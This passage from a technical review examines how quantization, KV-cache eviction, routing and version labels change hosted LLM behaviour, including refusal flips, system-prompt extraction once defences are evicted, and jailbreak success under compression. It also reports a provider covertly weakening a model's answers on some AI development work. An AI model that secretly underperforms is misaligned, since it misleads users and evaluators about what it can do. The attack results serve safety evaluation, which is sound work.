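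Quantization can also make a model more sensitive to other parts of the serving stack. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) compared answers that reused a cached prefix with answers that recomputed it. Each method gave identical answers when repeated, but the two methods disagreed on a large fraction of items once the model was quantized. Only 20 of these disagreements changed whether the answer was correct. The cached answer was correct in 13 of them and the recomputed answer in 7, a split compatible with chance.

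Changes in refusals don't necessarily balance in this way. If a model refuses 99 of 100 harmful test requests, 99 of the 100 possible changes are from refusing to answering.

### Quantized weights and refusals

Studies of quantized weights have reached different conclusions about safety, and *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) calls the earlier results inconclusive. The conclusions differ partly because "4-bit" can refer to many ways of rounding the weights.

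*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested 51 combinations of model and number format across six models of up to about 7 billion parameters. In the main llama.cpp formats, which range from a nominal 4 bits to 8, refusal rates changed by less than 3 points according to a judge model. The results were much worse for AWQ and GPTQ, two popular methods that use sample text to decide how to round weights to 4 bits. In 7 of 11 builds made with these methods, refusals of harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 points while the text quality score held steady or rose. Based on the judge model's labels, the largest drop was 57 points.

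The quality measures mostly compared a model's wording with reference texts. For the smallest model, one of these scores rose by more than 8 points as refusals collapsed. An operator who checked only for a drop would have approved the build, although a check for large changes in either direction would have caught the rise.

Quantization can also reduce a model's refusals more than its accuracy. In *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B kept its accuracy on medical questions better than the other four models, but its refusal rate for harmful medical requests fell from 37.3% to 30.7% at 4 bits. The choice of model affected refusals more than quantization did, with rates at 16 bits ranging from 10.2% to 74.9%.

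Averages across models can hide changes in opposite directions. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) measured how often small models refused 250 harmless requests. The average refusal rate was 18.6% at 16 bits and 19.1% at 4 bits, but one model's rate rose by 22.4 percentage points and another's fell by 15.2. None of the changes at 8 bits was statistically significant.

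In *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, Kaya (2026) tried to explain such contradictions using three chat models of 3 to 4 billion parameters. As a control, Kaya first rounded the weights to 8 bits. This changed the label (harmful or not) on 3% to 10% of prompts, but the overall rates did not change significantly. A changed label on one prompt is therefore weak evidence of a change in the model's general behaviour.

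At 4 bits, two of the models shifted in opposite directions. When Kaya wrote the first eight tokens of a compliant reply, Qwen2.5-3B produced harmful content 24.2% of the time, up from 18.0%. Llama-3.2-3B did not change in that test, but it complied with 34.8% of 400 jailbreak prompts (requests worded to get around a model's refusals), down from 45.0%. It also refused more harmless requests written in the same style, so it had not become better at recognising harm. The third model, Qwen3-4B, showed no significant change in either test.

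Kaya then tested whether any disturbance of the same size would have the same effect. Adding random noise as large as the rounding error, or shuffling the real errors among the weights, moved the two models' compliance by several points in either direction, but these shifts averaged close to zero. Reversing the sign of the real errors reversed the estimated shift, and adding half of the real error to Llama lowered its compliance by 5.8 points. So each shift came from the particular pattern of rounding. One of llama.cpp's 4-bit formats changed neither model, but a build from another program with the same number of bits per weight shifted Qwen2.5-3B. An operator therefore cannot predict the effect from the bit count and has to test the exact build.

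### Refusal flips from a quantized cache

In *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026) quantized only the cache and left the weights at 16 bits. They tested eleven chat models, with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters, on 1,894 prompts from five test sets. In most runs they simulated a low-bit cache by rounding each key and value and immediately converting it back. The WildGuard classifier labelled each reply as a refusal or not, and its labels matched those of human annotators on 94% of a sample of 200.

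Their main measure is the number of refusal flips as a share of the original refusals:

flip rate at b bits = (prompts refused at 16 bits and answered at b bits) / (prompts refused at 16 bits).

The table gives the flip rates for five of the models on AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests, with one scale per token.

| Model | 4 bits (%) | 3 bits (%) | 2 bits (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 90.3 | 80.6 | 80.2 |
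| Mistral-7B | 15.2 | 17.1 | 80.2 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 3.7 | 51.6 | 85.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.8 | 1.7 | 58.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.2 | 0.8 | 91.8 |

No low bit-width was safe for every model. Qwen-2.5-7B had already collapsed at 6 bits, whereas Gemma-2-9B kept almost all its refusals at 3 bits and lost them at 2. At 2 bits, Yi-1.5-9B largely lost the ability to tell unsafe requests from harmless ones. It refused 85.2% of harmless requests, up from 2.0%, and answered more than half of the unsafe ones that it had refused before.

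Xu and colleagues call the loss "silent" because operators usually monitor perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, and the loss may not show up in that measure. Their main example is Mistral-7B at 4 bits, which lost 15.2% of its refusals while its perplexity was only 1.03 times the baseline. But that 15.2% is a flip rate, which counts only changes from refusing to answering. Mistral refused 63.1% of the 520 AdvBench requests before quantization and 61.9% after, which works out at 328 and 322 refusals. About 50 requests changed from refused to answered, and about 44 changed the other way. The 50 newly answered harmful requests matter to anyone who relied on those refusals, but the net loss in overall safety is only six refusals in 520 requests. Most of the 15.2% is the kind of two-way change that Kaya saw even at 8 bits.

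Quantization cut the share of requests that Qwen-2.5-7B refused from 99% to 10%, but the damage also showed up in other measurements. At 6 bits, the model's perplexity was already 1,803 times the baseline. Ordinary tests would have given a warning even earlier, at 8 bits. The model still refused almost everything it had refused before, but the share of prompts on which it followed every formatting instruction in IFEval, a test of instruction following, fell from 69.5% to 59.9%.

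The result closest to commercial practice comes from Xu and colleagues, who ran Qwen-2.5-7B with vLLM's own FP8 cache on an NVIDIA GPU. With a 16-bit cache, the model refused 99 of 100 harmful requests. It answered 7 of those 99 (7.1%) with the e4m3 FP8 format and 30 (30.3%) with e5m2. Almost none of the change was towards refusal, so this was a real loss of refusals. In simulation, an 8-bit cache with evenly spaced levels flipped only 0.2% of refusals. These figures come from one small set of requests and the model that broke earliest in the study, and the 95% confidence interval for e4m3 runs from 3.5% to 13.9%. They still show that an operator can cause a large loss of refusals by changing one standard setting, and that the risk depends on which 8-bit format the cache uses.

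### Why some models lose their refusals

Xu and colleagues propose a geometric explanation in which refusal depends on a few directions among the thousands of dimensions in a model's activations, while perplexity depends on all of them. Noise that overwhelms those few directions can therefore destroy refusals while barely affecting perplexity. Xu and colleagues estimate that refusal is 100 to 1,000 times more vulnerable than perplexity, but this is an inference that assumes the refusal directions carry far less signal than average.

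The effect of a shared scale follows from the size of the steps. The average squared rounding error grows with the square of the step, and so with the square of the range. If a channel important for refusal has range R_c and the widest channel has range R, giving each channel its own scale removes a fraction

1 − R_c²/R²

of the squared error in that channel. In the earlier example, with ranges of 1 and 16, this is 1 − 1/256, or 99.6%. If the important channel is itself the widest, the fraction is zero and a finer scale gains nothing.

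Their diagnostic measures the same contrast in refusals. It has four steps:

1. Quantize the cache of one layer at a time on at least 50 prompts, and find the layer that causes the most refusal flips.
2. Count how many other layers also cause many flips.
3. At the worst layer, compare one shared scale with one scale per channel. The *per-channel reduction* is 1 minus the flip rate with separate scales divided by the flip rate with a shared scale.
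4. If the reduction is high, use a scale for each group of 64 channels. If it is lower, keep the most sensitive layers at 16 bits, where necessary together with the finer scales.

In Gemma-2-9B, separate scales removed all the refusal flips at the worst layer. Groups of 64 then cut the model's flip rate at 2 bits from 91.8% to 2.7%. In Qwen-2.5-7B, quantizing only the first layer to 3 bits flipped 68.8% of refusals, and separate scales removed only about half of those flips. With groups of 64, the fully quantized 4-bit cache still had a flip rate of 88.2%. Keeping the first two layers at 16 bits cut that rate to 1.9% and used 7% more cache memory. The diagnosis takes about 35 minutes of GPU time per model, and the repairs slow serving by less than 1%.

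The choice of quantizer can matter more than the number of bits. At 4 bits, KIVI, an established method that gives each key channel its own scale, flipped 13.8% of Qwen-2.5-7B's refusals, while a quantizer with one scale per token flipped 90.3%. This fits another result from the same study, that rounding the keys alone caused at least three quarters of the damage in eight of the nine models examined most closely.

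The theory is less complete than the repairs suggest. It predicts a class of models in which the important channels are the wide ones and giving each channel its own scale hardly helps, but per-channel scales gave a reduction of at least 50% in all eleven models. The theory also does not explain why such a model would lose its refusals at all, since wide channels keep most of their detail under a shared scale. Keeping Qwen's first four layers at 16 bits worked less well than keeping only the first two, so protecting more layers is not always better, and an operator has to test the repaired configuration too.

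### Dropping tokens from the cache

Eviction deletes the keys and values of some tokens and leaves the rest unrounded. An *eviction policy* is the rule for choosing which tokens to keep. StreamingLLM keeps the first few tokens and the most recent ones. H2O keeps the tokens that have received the most attention so far, and SnapKV keeps those that receive the most attention from the last part of the prompt.

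How much KV-cache compression lowers a model's scores depends heavily on the method. *Verify Before You Fetch* (2026) tested Qwen3.5-9B on tasks that required finding information in long texts, with the cache compressed to an eighth of its size. Two methods cut the average score from 54.4 to 4.0 and 1.6, while the best method kept it at 52.0.

In *The Pitfalls of KV Cache Compression*, Chen, Geh and colleagues (2025) tested five eviction policies on Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 14B, using prompts that contained several instructions. They found that some instructions failed much sooner than others. System prompts are a natural target for eviction because a provider reuses the same one for many requests. In one experiment, the system prompt had two parts, a *defence* forbidding the model to reveal its instructions and a *directive* on how to answer. A user then asked the model to repeat everything.

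When the defence came first, the models usually kept following the directive as the cache shrank, but they began to reveal it. At extreme compression the leaks declined, because the cache no longer held enough of the directive for the models to repeat it. When the directive came first, the models instead quickly stopped following it as the cache shrank.

The cause was uneven deletion. Suppose an engine using StreamingLLM compresses a 200-token system prompt, in which the first 80 tokens are the defence and the other 120 the directive, by keeping the first 4 tokens and the last 96. It keeps only 4 of the defence's 80 tokens (5%) but 96 of the directive's 120 (80%). *Fair eviction*, which Chen, Geh and colleagues propose, applies the policy to each part separately and keeps the same share of each, here 40 and 60 tokens. They scored it by averaging the gain in following the directive and the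 reduction in leaks, both on a scale from 0 to 1. Fair eviction improved StreamingLLM's score by about 0.2 and those of the other four policies by less than 0.05. Exempting a key sentence of the defence from deletion also helped. Both remedies require the engine to know where each instruction begins and ends. The experiments compressed only the system prompt, not a growing conversation.

Eviction can also weaken a model's resistance to jailbreaks. In *AnchorKV*, Ni and Lao (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B with automatically generated jailbreak prompts. When the FastKV compressor passed only 25% of tokens to the later layers, the success rate rose from 44.0% to 50.6% for prompts written with Llama-3.1-8B itself, and from 29.9% to 63.2% for prompts written with a Mistral model. Earlier work with SnapKV found that compression barely changed attack success, so this effect too depends on the method.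 Ni and Lao suggest that eviction can drop the words that show a request is harmful, leaving too little information in the later layers to trigger a refusal.

AnchorKV changes which tokens the compressor keeps. It subtracts the average key vector for harmless prompts from the average for harmful ones to get a direction associated with harm, which separates the two kinds of prompt almost perfectly. It then lowers the importance score of tokens whose keys point in that direction, so the compressor is more likely to delete them. This remedy is hard to reconcile with the proposed cause, because it also deletes words that signal harm. Ni and Lao report that a moderate penalty improves safety, but too strong a penalty removes the main content of the prompt and reverses the benefit.

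### What counts as a refusal

Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Keywords Drop but Classifiers Hold*, showed that an apparent loss of refusals can come from how testers count them. They gave Qwen2.5-3B 200 harmful requests, each after 2,048 tokens of neutral filler, and evicted everything from the KV cache except the first four tokens and the last 30%. A filter that looks for standard refusal phrases counted refusals in 98.0% of replies with the full cache and 80.5% after eviction. A classifier trained to recognise harmful answers counted 99.0% and 99.5% on the same replies. Accuracy on 100 mathematics questions stayed at 50%.

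The keyword filter and the classifier disagreed on 56 replies, and a human annotator agreed with the classifier on 53 of them. Most were *soft refusals*, in which the model gave no help but did not use a stock phrase. The gap was larger for Llama-3.2-3B with 4-bit weights, where the refusal rate measured by keywords fell from 96% to 39% while the rate measured by the classifier stayed at 100%. An operator relying on keywords would have mistaken a change of wording for a large drop in refusals.

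The gap vanished without the filler text, and also when SnapKV chose which tokens to keep. On another set of harmful requests, from the official HarmBench collection, both counts fell by 4.5 points, so eviction probably did cause a small real loss there. This study does not contradict Xu and colleagues, because they studied rounding instead of eviction and used a classifier instead of keywords. It does cast doubt on any reported fall in refusals that was measured only by counting stock phrases.

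Classifiers also make mistakes. In the test with a compliant opening, Kaya's judge model classified 21.1% of Qwen2.5-3B's replies as harmful, compared with 38.3% by human labels. Many replies began with something like a refusal, then started to comply at about the point where the test cut them off, after 128 tokens. These replies were labelled harmful by humans, but the judge often did not classify them that way. The increase in harmful replies at 4 bits was 6.2 points according to the judge and 19.4 points by human labels, although the latter figure has a wide margin of error.

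A fall in harmful answers can be just as misleading. Yang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Efficiency-Safety Dilemma in Large Reasoning Models*, tested three reasoning models with severe cache compression. On one set of jailbreak prompts, SnapKV cut the harmfulness score of a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model from 3.18 to 1.10. Across the models, however, refusals became rarer under cache compression and failed attempts to comply became more common. Yang and colleagues attribute the apparent gain in safety to weaker reasoning. Weaker reasoning cannot be the whole explanation, because 4-bit AWQ weights lowered the same model's score on a mathematics contest even more than SnapKV did but left its harmfulness score almost unchanged.

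A useful test separates refusals, harmful answers and failed attempts, lets replies finish, and has people check a sample that includes cases where the automatic judges agree.

### From open models to commercial services

All these results come from open-weight models, because researchers need control of the weights and the engine to change one number format at a time. Most of the models have fewer than 10 billion parameters, and several are generations behind the models companies now serve. Larger models seem to tolerate compression better, but heavy compression still changes their behaviour. When Xu and colleagues gave each cache channel of Qwen-2.5-72B its own scale, 1 of 19 refusals flipped at 4 bits and 17 at 2 bits. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen did far worse at 4 bits, but its cache used one scale per token, so the comparison exaggerates the benefit of size.

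For closed models, outsiders mostly do not know which formats, scales or eviction policies a provider uses, or whether the provider tested refusals with those settings. Even a statement that the weights are unchanged, like OpenAI's about GPT-5.2, does not reveal the precision of the cache. The open-model results therefore cannot be used to estimate a loss rate for a commercial service. They do show that an auditor would need to ask for the exact format and scale of the weights, activations and cache, any eviction policy, and safety results from that same combination.

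## How requests are routed to different servers and models

The router at the front of an endpoint selects which model answers a request and which *pool* of servers (a group with the same hardware and settings) runs that model. Two pools can run the same trained weights with different number formats, kernels or batch sizes, which can change the answers. Routing to a different model can change them much more because its weights are different. The user may see the same model name in either case.

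### Choosing a pool of servers

A provider can keep a separate pool of servers with more memory for long prompts, which need far more KV cache and could otherwise crowd out short ones. One of the bugs behind the 2025 complaints about Claude sent ordinary requests to servers set up for very long inputs. A router can also choose a pool by region, available chip type, or account tier, for example if some customers pay for faster replies.

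The same model name can refer to several configurations on the same day. Ristea and Mavroudis list gradual rollouts, A/B tests, and rules specific to a country or account as ordinary causes. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* says that on 6 August the company updated the biology safeguard on Claude Fable 5, a model released in June 2026. The update reached Anthropic's own apps and API first, and the Amazon, Google and Microsoft platforms were to follow. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* warns developers that the model behind an alias can change and depends on the access OpenAI has approved for them.

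Ristea and Mavroudis also measured how many configurations a single model name can cover. Some OpenAI responses include a "system fingerprint", a label for the backend configuration that produced them. Between March and May 2026, they collected 11,600 responses from each of six OpenAI model names, four of which were dated snapshots, using the same account, prompt and settings. They found between 37 and 223 different labels per name, and the most common label never accounted for more than 18.8% of a name's responses. Some of this variety must come from updates during the two months, and a new label does not prove that the answers changed, because OpenAI has not published exactly what the label covers.

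### Sticky sessions

Routers often send every request in a conversation to the same server, which already holds the conversation's KV cache. This is called *sticky* routing. A simple router calculates a number from the conversation or account ID and uses it to pick the server, so requests with the same ID always go to the same server.

Sticky routing concentrates a fault on fewer users. Suppose one of ten equally busy pools has a setting that makes all its answers bad, and every user sends 20 requests. If the router picks a pool at random for each request, users get two bad answers on average, and 88% of them get at least one. If it uses sticky routing and always sends each user to the same pool, 10% of users get 20 bad answers and the rest get none. The overall rate of bad answers is 10% in both cases, but with sticky routing most users can truthfully say that nothing is wrong. A tester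 with one account also has a 90% chance of missing the fault, however many requests they send.

### The GPT-5 router in ChatGPT

A provider can save money by sending easy questions to a cheaper model. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025, its announcement described a router that chose between a fast model and a slower reasoning model based on the type and difficulty of the conversation, the tools needed, and explicit requests to think hard. Smaller versions took over once a user reached a usage limit. The day after the launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the automatic switching had failed for part of the day, which made GPT-5 seem much less capable. He promised to make it clearer which model was answering. Developers using the API chose a model directly, so this router did not affect them.

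In September 2025 OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would also send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model regardless of which model the user had selected. Later that month, users who had chosen GPT-4o complained that a different model was answering some of their messages. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, replied that the router decided message by message and that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked. Users who did not ask could miss the switch, even though OpenAI had announced the policy.

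### Rerouted coding requests in Codex

In February 2026 OpenAI applied risk-based routing to its coding tool, Codex. The GPT-5.3-Codex system card describes a two-stage monitor in which a fast classifier picks out text about cybersecurity and a reasoning model then judges how dangerous it is. OpenAI used the results to send some high-risk traffic to a less capable model, among other things. On a set of deliberately difficult examples, the second stage was right about only 37.1% of the user prompts and 24.1% of the replies it flagged. Ordinary traffic would give different figures, but OpenAI acknowledged that it had accepted more false alarms so that it would miss fewer dangerous requests.

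OpenAI warned in its announcement of Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme for verified security professionals, that the monitors might affect developers doing security work. At first, Codex did not tell users when it rerouted them. In the forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a user reposted a statement, apparently from OpenAI, that the company still planned to add notifications. On 12 February another user noticed that the model had become slower and felt different, and turned on the tool's logs. The user reported in *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026) that the model field of an API response read "gpt-5.2-2025-12-11", which showed that the request had been rerouted.

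*Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that by April, Codex also displayed a notice. Flagged requests went to GPT-5.2 even if the user had selected the newer GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5. After repeated flags, all of an account's requests could go to GPT-5.2, including those unrelated to security, until the user resolved the flags or the restriction expired. Vaughan cites one user whose routine changes to a program's interface were flagged.

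OpenAI later let users choose whether to switch models. According to OpenAI's help page, an extra safety check for GPT-5.6 delays the answer and displays a message. The user can wait or retry with a faster, less capable model, and OpenAI promises that this control will not switch models silently. In the API, suspicious cybersecurity traffic can lead to an error or a temporary loss of access.

### The fallback on Claude Fable 5

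Claude Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to selected organisations, but the two differ in their safeguards. According to Anthropic's launch post, separate classifiers check for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or *distillation* (using a model's answers to train a competing one). When a classifier flags a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers it instead. Anthropic said that it would tell users whenever this happened, and that it happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

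Anthropic's apps show a notice explaining the switch and a label with the name of the model that answered. The conversation then stays on Opus unless the user switches back. The classifiers also check files, search results and stored memories, so text the user never typed can trigger the fallback. By autumn 2026, the replacement model depended on the topic, with Opus 5 for biology and Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity. Users could also turn off automatic switching, so that a flagged request paused the conversation instead.

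*Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) explains that the API works differently. It returns a refusal by default, and developers must request fallback to Opus 4.8 in every call. If Opus 4.8 answers, the response's model field names it, and the usage.iterations list records each model that handled the request. A separate marker shows where the switch occurred. Later turns in the conversation go directly to Opus 4.8 and carry no marker, so a program that looks only for markers would wrongly attribute them to Fable 5. In software that runs several AI agents at once, one agent can move to Opus 4.8 while the others stay on Fable 5. The developer receives all this information, but the app's users learn of the switch only if the app shows it.

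Fortune (2026) reported that, according to Fable 5's system card, Anthropic limited the model's effectiveness on some frontier AI development work as a safeguard, without telling the user. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Fable 5 still gave the answer, so the correct model name in a response would not have revealed the limits. WinBuzzer (2026) reported that, after researchers objected, Anthropic apologised and replaced the hidden limits with a visible fallback to Opus 4.8. WinBuzzer, unlike Fortune, describes the hidden limits as a defence against distillation. Anthropic's help page now lists both distillation and a narrow set of AI development tasks as reasons for a visible fallback.

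### How mixing hides a loss

Suppose that 90% of requests go to a model that answers 80% of questions correctly, and 10% go to one that answers 60% correctly. The average is

0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 60% = 78%.

If a share ρ of requests goes to a model that scores d points lower, the average score falls by ρd points. For example, if 10% of requests go to a model that scores 20 points lower, the average falls by only 2 points, although the users who reach that model see a 20-point drop.

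Such a small drop takes a large test to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two accuracies p₁ and p₂ at the usual 5% significance level, a tester needs about

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

questions in each of two independent samples. For 80% and 78%, this is about 6,500 questions before the change and 6,500 after it. If the responses show which model answered, the tester can compare the two models directly, and about 80 questions for each are enough.

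The text of responses alone is a much weaker guide to which model produced them. *API-TAIL* (2026) tested a method for detecting when responses under one open-weight model name come from a mixture of models. With 200 responses, the method detected the mixture at least 99% of the time when 10% came from a different family of models. In one setting, it almost never detected the mixture when 10% came from an earlier release of the same model, even with 400 responses. Fallbacks often use an older model from the same company, which may be similarly hard to detect.

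Routing by topic also makes ρ vary widely between users. Fable 5 fell back in fewer than 5% of sessions overall, but at launch it did so for most requests about biology and chemistry, so ρ was well above one half for a biologist. Tests on a single subject are affected in the same way. According to Anthropic's system card, Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tasks because the classifiers kept sending them to that model, while Mythos 5 scored far higher. For one set of cybersecurity results in the launch post, Anthropic ran Fable 5 in a mode that blocked flagged requests instead of passing them on. Fable 5 made no progress on those tasks, but the result does not measure how far a user could get with answers from Opus 4.8.

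### Safety benefits and the cost of secrecy

The main argument for safety routing is that it lets a provider release a stronger model to more people. In April 2026 Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to a small group of organisations. Two months later it released Fable 5, a model of similar ability, to everyone, and said that it performed essentially as well as Mythos 5 in sessions without a fallback. A fallback also does less harm than a refusal when the classifier wrongly flags a request, because the user still gets an answer from a capable model.

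Classifiers still flag some harmless requests, and how many they flag can change while the model's name stays the same. Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 for a time after the launch, then restored it with a new classifier, which it said flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. A programmer could therefore get answers from the weaker model more often than before, with no change to Fable 5's weights.

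One argument for hiding some safeguards is that a visible fallback lets attackers see that an attempt has failed, which makes the safeguard easier to probe. But Anthropic already used visible fallbacks for cybersecurity and biology, where it was worried about catastrophic misuse, so the case for hiding only the limits on AI development was weak. Although those limits affected only 0.03% of all traffic, they could have affected most of the requests in a test of Fable 5's skill at AI development. Researchers would then have mistaken deliberately weakened answers for the model's real ability.

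Disclosure also matters to paying customers. When Fable 5 visibly falls back, Anthropic charges the Opus rate for the replacement answer, and the customer can rephrase the request or use another service. A customer who receives a secretly weakened answer has no reason to do either. Evaluators can guard against ordinary rerouting by saving the model field of every response and reporting a separate score for each model. Saving that field would have revealed the Codex switch in February, but not the hidden limits on Fable 5.

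## What providers disclose and what version labels guarantee

The model field of a response shows which model answered, but responses with the same model field can come from different serving configurations. To learn about the rest of the stack, outsiders depend on what the provider chooses to publish: version names, changelogs, status pages, system cards, retirement notices and a few extra fields in each response. These sources contain a good deal of information about weights and prices, but very little about number formats, chips or kernels.

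### Referential stability

Ristea and Mavroudis use *referential stability* for the property a version label needs for test results to carry over from one occasion to another. A label is stable in a context if it always leads to the same configuration there. The context can be a period, a country, a group of users or a combination of these.

Formally, a *resolution* r turns an identifier into a configuration. Let r(i; c) be the configuration that identifier i reaches on occasion c, or ⊥ if the name leads nowhere. Then i is stable over a set of occasions C if there is a single s such that

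r(i; c) = s for every c in C.

Whether a name is stable can therefore depend on what it is used for. If a provider replaces its kernels on the first of every month, the name is stable for a researcher who runs an experiment in the second week of March, but not for an auditor who wants a certificate to hold for a year.

Ristea and Mavroudis compare this with Git, the system most programmers use to track versions of their code. A Git branch is a name that moves whenever someone adds work. A tag marks a release and stays in place only because people agree not to move it. Git calculates a commit hash from the content itself, so different content gets a different hash. A pinned snapshot of a hosted model is most like a tag, because customers rely on the provider not to change it and cannot tell from the name whether it has changed.

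A safety claim is *bound* if the name it relies on is stable over the context in which people will use the claim, and still leads to a configuration. (Without the second condition, a retired name that always returned an error would count.) An unbound claim may be true of the tested configuration, but nobody can return to it to check. Regulators met this problem after reports in December 2025 that xAI's model Grok could produce sexualised images of minors. According to Ristea and Mavroudis, it remains unclear which version produced the images and which version xAI deployed as a fix.

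### Pinned names and aliases

An *alias* is a name that the provider can point to a newer model, while a pinned snapshot is supposed to stay the same. The form of a name doesn't reliably show which kind it is. Before the Claude 4.6 generation, Anthropic put dates in its pinned names and offered short aliases without them, so claude-sonnet-4-5 pointed to the newest dated version of that model. Names from 4.6 onwards have no date, but Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* explains that claude-sonnet-4-6 is a pinned snapshot.

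OpenAI's naming is harder to interpret. Its *GPT-6 Astra* page lists snapshots and aliases together, and the only entry is the undated gpt-6-astra. In its changelog, OpenAI calls chat-latest a "snapshot", although the name points to whatever model ChatGPT is using and OpenAI updated it four times between late June and late November 2026. OpenAI also sometimes updates a model without changing its product name, as it did with GPT-5.5 Instant in an update announced for ChatGPT and the API in May 2026.

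Anthropic gives the most explicit account of what a pinned model name covers. It promises that it "does not update the weights or configuration of an existing model ID". Later on the same page, however, it says that the weights stay fixed but the infrastructure around them can change, including the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic, which occasionally causes minor differences in behaviour. It tells customers that if a stable model starts to behave differently, an infrastructure update is the most likely cause.

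The page does not mention number formats, chips, kernels or the KV cache, though Anthropic's list of components begins with "such as" and may cover them. It is also unclear whether "fixed" weights could include a copy rounded to 8 bits, since its numbers differ but an engineer might well call it the same model. In 2025 Anthropic had promised more, describing snapshots with the same date as "identical across all platforms" and unchanging. That is hard to reconcile with a service that runs on three kinds of chip, unless "identical" referred only to the weights.

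OpenAI says on its GPT-6 Astra page that snapshots let customers lock in a version so that "performance and behavior remain consistent". A post in the forum thread *Realtime floating tag does not point to the newest model* quotes a stronger promise OpenAI made about pinned models in 2023: "we won't make changes that impact the outputs". Taken literally, that would rule out even a new kernel that rounds differently. OpenAI's API reference now describes outputs as variable by nature and advises customers to pin a version and run their own tests. None of these statements mentions precision, hardware or serving software, or gives a tolerance, so a customer cannot tell how much a snapshot's behaviour could change before OpenAI had broken its promise.

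Google labels its models by lifecycle stage. In mid-2025, its *Gemini models* listed gemini-2.5-flash as stable and gemini-2.5-flash-preview-05-20 as a preview. In its cloud documentation, Google defines the latest stable models as those it recommends for new projects, and retired models as those it has permanently switched off. These definitions help a customer choose a model name and know when it will stop working, but they do not cover precision, hardware or serving software.

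An open-weight model's name usually identifies a public set of weights, which many companies can serve under that name. OpenRouter forwards requests to such hosts. According to a mirrored copy of its documentation, its rules on versions and breaking changes apply to the API, while the hosts add and remove models independently. OpenRouter generates its changelog automatically from differences in the API's formal specification. A host's switch from 16-bit to 8-bit weights would not alter that specification, so it would not appear in the changelog.

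### Labels inside the response

OpenAI's most detailed label is the system_fingerprint field, which Ristea and Mavroudis found to vary widely under each model name. OpenAI advises developers to treat a new value as a sign that something has changed. Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 values by sending sets of 100 identical requests at temperature zero with a fixed seed. The value can depend on a request's settings, but these were constant, so any variation had to come from OpenAI's side.

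| Model name | Distinct values | Share of the commonest value (%) |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | 37 | 18.8 |
| gpt-4o-2024-11-20 | 77 | 14.8 |
| gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | 129 | 10.2 |
| gpt-4o | 137 | 10.4 |
| gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | 163 | 8.4 |
| gpt-4.1 | 223 | 7.2 |

If p_k is the share of responses with value k, and m is the largest of these shares, the chance that two randomly chosen responses have the same value is

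Σ p_k² ≤ m Σ p_k = m.

Even for the most consistent model name, two responses from the collection would match less than 19% of the time. For gpt-4.1, they would match at most 7.2% of the time.

The fingerprint values carry some information about the model. The alias gpt-4o shared 121 of its 137 values with the August 2024 snapshot and none with the other two dated versions, which fits OpenAI's documentation of which snapshot the alias pointed to. The fingerprint evidently depends on both the snapshot and something else that can change while the snapshot stays the same.

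These results justify the conclusion that system_fingerprint cannot serve as a stable reference, but a new value shows only that the configuration changed, which may not affect behaviour. Ristea and Mavroudis define a name as failing only when it reaches "materially different" configurations, yet they counted fingerprints without comparing the answers. Checking whether answers differ more between fingerprints than within each one would help to settle whether behaviour changed. An unchanged fingerprint is also limited evidence of stability, because the field may not cover every component.

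OpenAI has deprecated the fingerprint field and does not include it in the newer Responses API. Tool calling with GPT-6 Astra requires that API, so an evaluator who tests the model as an agent gets no fingerprint. GPT-6 Astra also returns no logprobs and does not accept a custom temperature, so evaluators lose two other ways to look for small changes.

A request can also select a *service tier*, which belongs in an evaluator's records. OpenAI sells faster processing under the same model names. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it advertised Fast mode as up to 2.5 times as fast as standard processing and Ultrafast as up to 14 times. On 30 July 2026, it replaced its Priority tier with Fast mode and automatically switched requests for Priority to the new tier. OpenAI called this change backward compatible, meaning that existing programs keep working. Its changelog entries on the tiers give speeds and prices,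 but not whether the answers match those from standard processing.

### Changelogs, status pages and retirement notices

A changelog entry is most useful when it identifies the affected models and tasks. On 25 September 2026, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI announced that it had fixed an image-encoding bug that made both models worse at understanding images. It recommended that customers who use images rerun their evaluations. The model names stayed the same, so an image-test score from the first three days may describe a configuration that OpenAI no longer serves. The changelog doesn't commit OpenAI to listing every change to its serving stack, so readers can infer much less from the absence of an entry.

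Status pages report problems sooner but in less detail. On 27 October 2026 OpenAI posted *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026). In the first notice, OpenAI listed three affected parts of the API and said it was investigating a potential issue. Customers could not tell from this notice whether answers were slow, failing or wrong.

Early notices can also miss the start and extent of a problem. In a September 2025 notice that Willison (2025) quotes, Anthropic dated one bug back to 5 August, about a month earlier. On 12 September, Anthropic added Opus 3 to the list of models affected by a second bug. Anyone who found no incident on the status page in mid-August and concluded that the models were unaffected would have been wrong.

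System cards, the reports that companies publish with new models, describe what the company tested at one point in time. Ristea and Mavroudis note that a system card does not guarantee that the model's name will keep pointing to the same configuration. The cards can still show which safeguards were active during a test, as with the hidden limits on Claude Fable 5.

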